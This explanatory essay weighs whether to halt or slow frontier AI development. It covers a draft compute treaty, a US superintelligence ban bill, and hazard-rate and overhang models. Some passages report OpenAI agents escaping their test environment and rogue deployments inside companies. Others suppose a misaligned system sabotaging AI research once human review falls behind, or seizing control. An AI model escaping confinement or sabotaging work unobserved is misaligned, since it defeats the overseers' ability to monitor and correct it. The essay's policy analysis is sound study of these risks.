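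A developer that hopes to go as far as is safe and then stop may stop too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. The developer may also be slow to notice the danger. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026.

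A mistake at that point could be permanent, because people can't correct a system that has overpowered them. Scher and colleagues don't expect society to adapt in time, though Narayanan hopes it will. Some technologies favor the attacker, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new AI first.

Scher and colleagues conclude that development has to stop before the dangerous system exists. Until then, they add, governments only have to control training. Once such a model exists, anyone with a copy could do harm just by running it, so governments would have to control use as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

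The argument doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and consider this far too high to accept. If only people now alive count, and AI would prevent every death, then removing a 10% risk justifies a delay of up to about 14 years, the break-even point. Justifying a halt of several decades requires a higher risk, lower expectations of AI's medical benefits, or some concern for future generations.

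### Why audits don't answer the argument

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety rules, reported its test results honestly and protected its models from theft. To check whether a superintelligence will be safe, the auditor would need an alignment method that is known to work, and none exists. Scher and colleagues say regulators and international standards bodies don't know of one either. Even the most thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues describe is designed to catch deception, so a company that was honest but wrong about its model could pass.

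David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier AI development in every country.

This objection is strong against compliance audits and against any system that automatically approves a model when reviewers run out of time. It is much weaker against a license that requires a developer to prove its model safe, which would amount to a halt until someone can supply the proof. Supporters of strict licensing and supporters of a halt may therefore want the same thing in practice, at least for now.

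### Warnings from inside Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press.

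Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. In the post, Coxon asked other researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions", and in October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Coxon was more cautious about policy than Krueger, saying only that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models.

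Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning such a system and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

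The 10% isn't based on a calculation, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment. Still, the figure isn't unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger also stayed at Anthropic. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to keep working on frontier AI, because that depends on what they think would happen if they stopped.

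### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much compute anyone can use to train a model.

| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training is a hundredth of the amount at which the California, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, which took about four times as much training as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

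Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed a quadrillion operations a second, 16 hidden chips would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors would have physical access to them. Whether rival states could verify each other's compliance is a difficult question. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

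The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because better methods produce more capable models from the same chips. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. After n years at that rate, a training run of C operations can do what now takes

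C × 3ⁿ

A legal run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore match today's runs of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. A run small enough to need no approval would match them in a little over eight years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. The treaty would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and checks that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

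The draft treaty's limits were meant to stop development before AI could automate AI research, but METR has since found that AI is already speeding up that research at Anthropic. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a treaty signed today might have to control how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to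 ban artificial superintelligence" (2026). Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing their bill to ban it. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system able to "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which could describe an ordinary chatbot. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

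Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill has little chance of passing. Republicans control Congress, and Trump told the United Nations the day before it was introduced that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Like the other pending AI bills, it will lapse in January. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and hopes some Republicans might support it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

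Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

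That is a serious fault in the bill, but it does not weaken the argument for a halt. Congress could fix it by banning new training and letting people keep the models they have, as the draft treaty does. A narrower bill on recursive self-improvement would also need more careful wording, since Reason points out that the current bill mentions the term once and never defines it.

### Replies to the premises

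Some opponents deny that the danger is real. Trump, for example, calls it a hoax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accepts that safety matters but says companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. His argument doesn't answer Scher and colleagues, who say that developers lack the knowledge, because a company can want to align its AI and still not know how.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a better reply. They say more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more reliably most of the time, though the consequences are worse when they don't. They also hope that AI will help solve alignment. If it does, developers could know much more when superintelligence arrives than they do today. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei said that on the right path the chance of something going wrong is "very low".

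Scher and colleagues answer that early AI systems doing research may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while systems capable enough to solve it may themselves be dangerous. Developers would have to align those systems first or get honest work from unaligned ones. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble" at these stakes. Neither side can settle this by observing present models, which are too weak to show how a superintelligence would behave.

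Barnett argues that technologies become safe through use. This is an objection to a different premise, that the first serious failure would be final, but it applies only to accidents that people survive.

### Whether a halt is possible

For years, many people who feared AI wouldn't consider slowing it down. Katja Grace listed their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay for AI Impacts. They thought a slowdown would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones win, that worldwide coordination was hopeless, and that regulators were too ignorant to help. Some didn't want to antagonize friends who worked on capabilities. Others hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI would bring, or disliked sounding like Luddites.

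Grace thought these people applied a double standard, because they were willing to try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness but considered it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. The essay lists many valuable technologies that societies have held back because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement. Grace had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

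These examples show that restraint is common, though few of the technologies attracted nearly as much money as AI does now. One of them also shows how restraint can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might not have worked, but Barnett could cite the case as a warning about delay.

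Amodei used to argue that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was unworkable. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, because nobody could make them comply. He has since changed his mind about slowing down but still opposes a halt. In September he told CNN that if careful developers go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he also thinks refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits.

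The argument about authoritarian countries concerns whether stopping is feasible, so a person can accept it and still agree with every premise of the case for stopping. It is also less decisive than it was, because Amodei now wants democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian states on pacing, and the inspections needed to enforce a speed limit could help enforce a halt.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, thinks people exaggerate how strongly competition pushes countries to race. In a 2026 essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if the rival is already racing, because you would be safer and would prefer the world that follows. But if the rival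 is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

Suppose you value a future led by your country at 1, a shared future at s, and extinction at 0. If your rival holds back, you should do the same as long as

0.9 × s > 0.5

which is true whenever a shared future is worth more than about 56% of one you lead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, so assuming that the other side will cheat can make both of them race. Carlsmith acknowledges that the logic fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will race whatever the other does. Trump's speech to the United Nations suggests that the United States now has such a government.

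### What a halt would cost

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". It gave the same reasons as proponents of the argument from delay, who accept that the danger may be real but dispute whether avoiding it is worth what would be given up.

Other critics fear that controls on research would remain after they were no longer needed. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because whoever first built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could gain unrivaled power. But this could happen only if someone succeeded in aligning it, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely without a halt.

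It is also unclear how the halt would end. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers can't test those methods on a superintelligence before anyone builds one, so they would have to judge from weaker systems. Advocates of pacing want to make the same kind of judgment now. A halt would let people make it with more evidence and without a race, but they could still be wrong, and a cautious government could keep asking to extend the halt.

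Carlsmith accepts the central argument for restraint. If humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, he writes, then people who rule out a slowdown are planning to die in those futures. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now, to use if the evidence gets worse. He would also make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral outsider certified its safety case, much as regulators do for nuclear power.

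But Carlsmith thinks some kinds of restraint could do more harm than good. An international halt could concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly planned halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The strictest bans could also block the alignment research that a halt is meant to allow time for. Carlsmith therefore rejects the view that people worried about AI should largely give up on technical safety work and campaign for restraint instead.

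He also worries about overhang, the unused compute and methods that could let capabilities jump when a halt ends. The draft treaty deals with only part of this problem. Its research ban would prevent new methods from accumulating, but companies could keep making chips to run existing models. A government that abandoned the treaty after ten years might have far more compute for its first big training run than anyone has today. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to allow the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

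## Does faster progress itself raise the chance of catastrophe?

Whether faster AI progress is dangerous in itself, as people who want to slow it down often assume, depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up each month that a system of a given capability exists, because criminals have more time to misuse it and it has more time to escape control. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, because nobody has yet seen how the new system behaves.

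Faster progress reduces total state hazard, since AI spends less time at each dangerous level. If an advance is equally dangerous at any pace, speed has no effect on total step hazard. On those assumptions alone, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. A slowdown helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, or if advances are less dangerous when made slowly.

### The hazard rate

Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of pacing, combines them in one formula:

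λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. F is the capability of the best system, and speed is how much F rises in a month. The state hazard, h(F), comes from having a system that capable, and the step hazard, k(F), comes from each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

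The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the hazard rate added up over time. If H is 0.1, the probability is 9.5%. If H is 1, it is 63%.

In an invented example, state hazard is 0.01 a month, step hazard totals 0.3 over development, and progress is steady. If nobody learns anything about safety, developing the final system in 18 months gives a total hazard of 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48. Stretching the same work over 36 months gives 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66. The slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe from 38% to 48%.

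Now suppose safety knowledge grows by 0.1 a month, which removes nearly a tenth of the remaining hazard each month. If development takes T months, the total hazard is

H = (0.01 + 0.3/T) × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / 0.1

This comes to 0.223 for 18 months and 0.178 for 36 months, so the same slowdown cuts the risk from 20% to 16%. AI still spends longer at each dangerous level, but developers make most of the advances after they have learned more about safety.

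The result changes again if safety knowledge grows with capability instead of time. Researchers might learn mainly by studying better models, as Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria implies. If they gain the same 1.8 units of safety knowledge on the way to the final system, however long it takes, then slowing down adds months of exposure but no knowledge, and the risk rises from 20% to 26%.

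| How safety knowledge grows | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38% | 48% |
| With capability, to 1.8 by the end | 20% | 26% |
| With time, by 0.1 a month | 20% | 16% |

If knowledge grows with time, there is a simple test for whether to take twice as long. Let a be the total state hazard at the original pace, b the total step hazard, and s the monthly growth in safety knowledge. Doubling the time from T to 2T lowers the risk when

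s > ln(1 + 2a/b) / T

In the example, s has to exceed about 0.044, so safety work must remove a little over 4% of the remaining hazard each month. The required rate would fall to about 1% a month if state hazard made up only a tenth of the original 0.48, and rise to 15% if it made up nine-tenths. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so people who agree on the formula can still disagree about whether to slow down.

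### When to slow down

Real progress probably won't be steady. Gan models the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. That risk is an assumption, and far above the median answer in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also assumes the danger rises steeply with capability, so three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

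Without any safety work, a month with the final system in this scenario carries about 1,200 times the state hazard of a month with the first system. Slowing down early therefore adds little danger, but slowing down near the end can add a great deal unless safety research is productive.

Gan tests a case where safety research achieves nothing. There, a 21-month lag on the models used for AI research raises the risk by 16.8 percentage points because most of the delay comes near the end. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly and raise the risk by 5.4 points.

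A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If a fast catch-up is more dangerous than that, the early pause could raise the risk, which is the concern about overhang.

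Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely seems to conflict with this. They are compatible if a finished system is fairly safe while its developer limits its use, but METR's finding that rogue deployments could start inside AI companies makes that safety harder to assume.

### Why faster growth can be safer

The most developed argument that speed reduces danger concerns technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) is by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They start with a world in which all the risk is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Total hazard is then

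H = ∫ δ(A) / speed dA

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A. Society passes through every level on the way up, and the risk it runs at each one is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it stays. Doubling the speed through a dangerous range halves the risk of crossing it. People living through the acceleration may think it reckless, because the hazard rate rises sooner, but they also get past the danger sooner.

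Standing still is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard stays constant and the chance of catastrophe keeps rising toward certainty. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, that chance is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Moving back to an earlier, safer level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

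Faster progress can lower the chance of catastrophe only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any pace. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people who believe humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" rarely give a good reason for thinking it will end.

### The role of safety spending

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reason that safety is a luxury. A poor society accepts dangerous technology to consume more. As people get richer, they care more about staying alive, as in Jones's model, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in models of pollution.

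In the model, each society chooses x, the fraction of its possible consumption that it keeps instead of giving up for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how much sacrifice reduces the danger. Safety has to be affordable, so β must be larger than α. Otherwise society couldn't lower the hazard even by spending all its new wealth on safety.

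Survival also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value in Jones's model. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, society never spends enough on safety and a catastrophe eventually happens. In that case, faster growth may shorten the expected time until catastrophe by cutting short a long period when technology and danger are both low.

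When γ is above 1, faster growth also increases safety spending even before people become rich, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose.

The gains from faster progress can be small. In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Rushing a technology to achieve the jump would cancel the whole gain if it added a 1.1% chance of catastrophe. The benefit would be much larger if today's hazard were 1% a year, but only if that hazard came from the passage of time and not from the advances themselves.

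In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate that is above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

The 2024 paper also gives a case in which acceleration is disastrous. In this case, safety improves over time regardless of technology, so the hazard rate is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology stands still at A = 1, total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, survival falls to 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Advocates of pacing similarly worry that faster capabilities research won't leave enough time to develop safety methods.

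### When the danger comes from the advance

Danger may come from developing a technology instead of having it. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to speed^ζ. Since faster progress also takes less time, the total risk of reaching a given level is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to the total hazard, just as waiting longer between pulls of the trigger makes Russian roulette no safer. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard, because experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together. At ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total hazard by 29%.

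State hazard is still a reason not to go too slowly. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper as saying that the safest growth rate may be finite when step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the invented example with no safety learning, the risk at ζ = 2 is 50% if development takes nine months, 38% if it takes 18, and 40% if it takes 36. The risk is lowest, at 37%, when development takes about 23 months.

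This makes a slowdown very different from a halt. With ζ = 1 and no safety learning, going at half speed does not reduce step hazard, while stopping permanently avoids all remaining step hazard. Someone can therefore believe that slowing down is useless but that a halt would work, if existing systems are reasonably safe. If those systems are dangerous, a permanent halt leaves people living with them indefinitely.

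Good safety policy makes speed easier to defend even when advances are dangerous. Once society has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, so acceleration lowers risk even when step hazard rises much faster than speed. But a limit this high depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the advantage. AI safety involves both kinds of measure, since one monitoring program can cover many training runs but researchers have to study each new model separately.

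### Whether AI fits the argument

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies when every relevant technology speeds up equally. Accelerating capabilities research is narrower than that. Gan assumes that a leading company puts half its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety, and doubling the computing power for capabilities but not for safety would not be a balanced acceleration. AI that speeds up all of science could restore the balance, but only if people used it to improve safety as quickly as capabilities.

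Governments may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens could lower the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all of biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of such selective development could be valuable if transformative AI is close. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because they compare speeds along one path and leave open whether a better one exists.

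The timescale is a bigger problem. A commenter on an earlier draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. The question has become more pressing now that the AI Futures Project expects the most dangerous period to last months. With the simulation's values, the hazard rate eventually halves each time the economy's potential consumption grows 32-fold, which takes about 170 years at 2% growth. Even if AI raised growth to 10% a year, potential consumption would rise only 15% in 18 months, which would lower the hazard rate by about 3%. These values are partly illustrative, but any argument that relies on people becoming rich enough to pay for safety depends on there being enough time for that growth.

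The results that depend on safety spending also assume that society spends sensibly on it. The planner in the model must respond as the danger changes, though it doesn't need to care much about distant generations. Competition may prevent AI companies from responding this way, however wealthy society becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefits of acceleration, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

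The argument gives little support to fast AI research without regulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by leading society to regulate dangerous technology strictly sooner. It supports speed under external accountability much better than it supports letting companies police themselves.

Some popular accounts leave out these conditions. 2PM concludes that risk is "outrun", and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* ends by warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. *AI acceleration* also reports Aschenbrenner's warning that an international race through an intelligence explosion would create extreme risks.

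A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another forum discussion, suspected that hurrying through the danger stops working if the peak in risk is high enough. This is wrong if all the risk is state risk and society is certain to pass the peak, because a higher peak then makes it more important to spend less time there. The objection holds if people can stop before the peak, as advocates of a halt believe, or use a delay to lower it, as advocates of pacing believe.

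The argument also holds only if the dangerous period is followed by a safe one. In the main scenario, Gan counts hazard only until AI surpasses top experts, assuming that such a system, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would be more dangerous than anything before it. If they are right, reaching it sooner doesn't shorten the dangerous period and may cut short the safer period before it.

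The dangers of nuclear weapons and pandemics don't justify faster AI progress on their own. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, an 18-month delay exposes humanity to about a 0.15% chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI. Slowing down would be worth that exposure if it cut the danger from AI by even one percentage point. The safety case for speed is strong only if living with almost-finished AI is itself very dangerous and finishing it would end that danger.

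### How speed could make each advance more dangerous

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but there are several plausible reasons it might be above 1.

One way faster progress could raise the chance of catastrophe is by leaving developers less time to test each system. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of containing a catastrophic flaw, and testers who work on it before its first use find half of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how the risk changes with the time available for testing.

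| Testing time per model | Risk from each model | Risk from ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.3% | 3% |
| Two months | 1.25% | 12% |
| One month | 2.5% | 22% |

Cutting the testing time from four months to two quadruples the risk from each model. A company could respond by hiring twice as many testers, and if they found flaws twice as fast, the extra speed would do no harm. But extra testers can't speed up every test, because some problems appear only after a system has worked on a long project or interacted with many people. Other flaws may escape every test researchers know how to run, however long they test.

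Faster progress also gives developers less time to act on warnings. A model might misbehave in a minor way months before a stronger one could do the same thing with terrible results, but the warning is useful only if developers can understand and fix the problem in between. When *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI covers the second half of the capability range in about three months. A safety team that needs four months to fix a new problem would be too late, even if it noticed the first sign at the halfway point.

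Noticing a problem also takes time. OpenAI took two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. AI time horizons now grow by about 9% in two weeks. If progress were ten times as fast, they would become 2.4 times as long before anyone knew something had gone wrong.

Some dangers may arrive without an earlier, milder form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports the view that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up their systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. Smaller jumps would help more than longer waits between large ones, which wouldn't reveal such a capability in advance. Developers could test after each small jump and would be less likely to go far past the point where the danger appeared. A rule that limited the size of each advance might therefore reduce step hazard even if it barely changed the average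 speed of progress.

The third reason is that AI increasingly builds AI, and people can check only a limited amount of its work. In Gan's main scenario, research speeds up 28-fold over the 18 months. Suppose the work to be reviewed grows at the same rate, and people can review all of it at the start. If their capacity doesn't grow, they could review less than 4% of it by the end. A misaligned system would then have far more opportunities to sabotage the work unnoticed.

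In both the testing and reviewing examples, the risk added by speed levels off. If testers have almost no time to find flaws, the risk from each model is already close to 5% and can't rise much further. Once people review almost none of the work, speeding it up hardly changes the share that goes unchecked. Extra speed therefore adds the most risk while human oversight still works, so a slowdown would reduce step hazard more through these routes if it began before people lost the ability to follow what AI was doing.

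Developers can also use AI to test and monitor other AI. If automated checks became faster and remained reliable, research could accelerate without making each advance more dangerous. But people would then have to trust the systems doing the checking, and a flaw shared by the monitor and the model could spread through many generations of models before anyone found it.

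## Would extra time make AI safer?

A slowdown makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to make safety progress with the models they have, and if that progress still protects people from later, more capable systems. It can do harm if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime and capabilities then jump suddenly.

### The overhang argument

Slowing down can create an overhang of unused compute and methods. If a government stopped frontier training for a year, factories would keep making chips and academics would keep publishing better algorithms. The first training run after the pause could then be far larger and more efficient than the last one before it.

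Gan's model illustrates how much of a pause this can cancel. In the main scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling its compute doubles the speed of its research. A company that pauses for a year at the start therefore resumes at twice its old speed and finishes only about five months later than if it had never paused. The pause adds twelve months at the beginning, when AI is less dangerous, but shortens the more dangerous period that follows by nearly seven months.

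OpenAI may already have created a small overhang by accident, if the sudden fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 came partly from catching up.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, has used the overhang argument to defend that work. Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the related point that the more chips and efficient algorithms the world has accumulated, the easier it is for a misaligned AI to seize control.

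### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company in London, answered that removing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to work through a problem in text before it answers. For a few years, only a small group around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick. Once it became public, developers trained models to use it, and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture thinks the earlier obscurity slowed AI down and gave everyone more time.

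Conjecture also argued that nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe to unlock in which models. In its view, each advance is a gamble that becomes more likely to end badly for humanity as models improve.

Another part of the reply is wrong. Conjecture claimed that a small speed-up early on grows into a much larger one, because progress compounds. Suppose capabilities follow

C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

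and a discovery multiplies them by m. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by ln(m)/k, whether the discovery comes in 2023 or 2026. Critics pointed this out at the time. A discovery can bring the danger forward by more than that only if it raises the growth rate itself, for example by attracting investors, as ChatGPT did.

Conjecture's warning about motives is more persuasive. Companies earn money and prestige from capabilities, so they will find arguments for advancing them more easily than arguments for holding back. One company can also go ahead without anyone else's consent. Conjecture therefore wanted an overwhelming case before anyone sped up AI in the name of safety.

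### Time now and time later

Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced might bring the most dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and training new researchers still take time. The half year regained later would also be worth more than half a year now, since society invests more in safety, and safety research is much more useful, when the danger is close.

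The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. Let r be the share of each year gained now that disappears later, and v the value of a later year compared with a year now. Slowing down pays when

r × v < 1

In Christiano's example, r is one half and v is two, which is exactly break-even. In Gan's scenario, where a year's pause loses nearly seven months, v would have to be below about 1.8 for the pause to be a net gain. Christiano thought most of the safety work of the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller.

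Even so, Christiano concluded that faster progress had probably been harmful since about GPT-3, though less harmful than people assumed. Conjecture agreed but thought the harm began with GPT-2. Christiano also allowed that faster progress in 2023 might turn out to have been good if useful safety work had to wait for models worth studying. Amodei now says something similar about the 2023 pause letter.

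There is little evidence about r. Preliminary, unpublished work at AI Impacts on past advances in AI and other technologies suggested that large advances did not affect the rate of progress afterward. If that is true of frontier AI, r is close to zero and a slowdown keeps nearly all the time it gains. But the data set was small, and the researchers did no rigorous statistical analysis.

Christiano's argument against slowing down early also supports slowing down late, when extra time is most valuable. Someone who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months, as Christiano now does, should think we have already reached that later period.

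### What people do with the time

The AI Futures Project favors slowing down, but one of its researchers warns that a slowdown that comes too early or that governments manage badly can be worse than none. Such a slowdown could use up the political will needed for a better one later, waste a lead over rivals, and leave more compute available for a faster, more dangerous race afterward.

On this view, a good five-year slowdown could reduce the danger far more than a bad ten-year one. Much depends on whether researchers study the right kind of AI. If the world had slowed down for years before the invention of the transformer, researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned. The benefit also depends on whether developers use the time to accept a "safety tax", the extra compute that a safer method needs to do the same job. For example, they could keep models reasoning in text that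 people can read, even if other ways of reasoning would be more efficient.

A slowdown could also give AI systems time to do the safety research. The researcher thinks alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. If so, one or two extra years of work by humans alone would barely help. The best slowdown would then let AI become capable enough to do much of the research while people could still control it.

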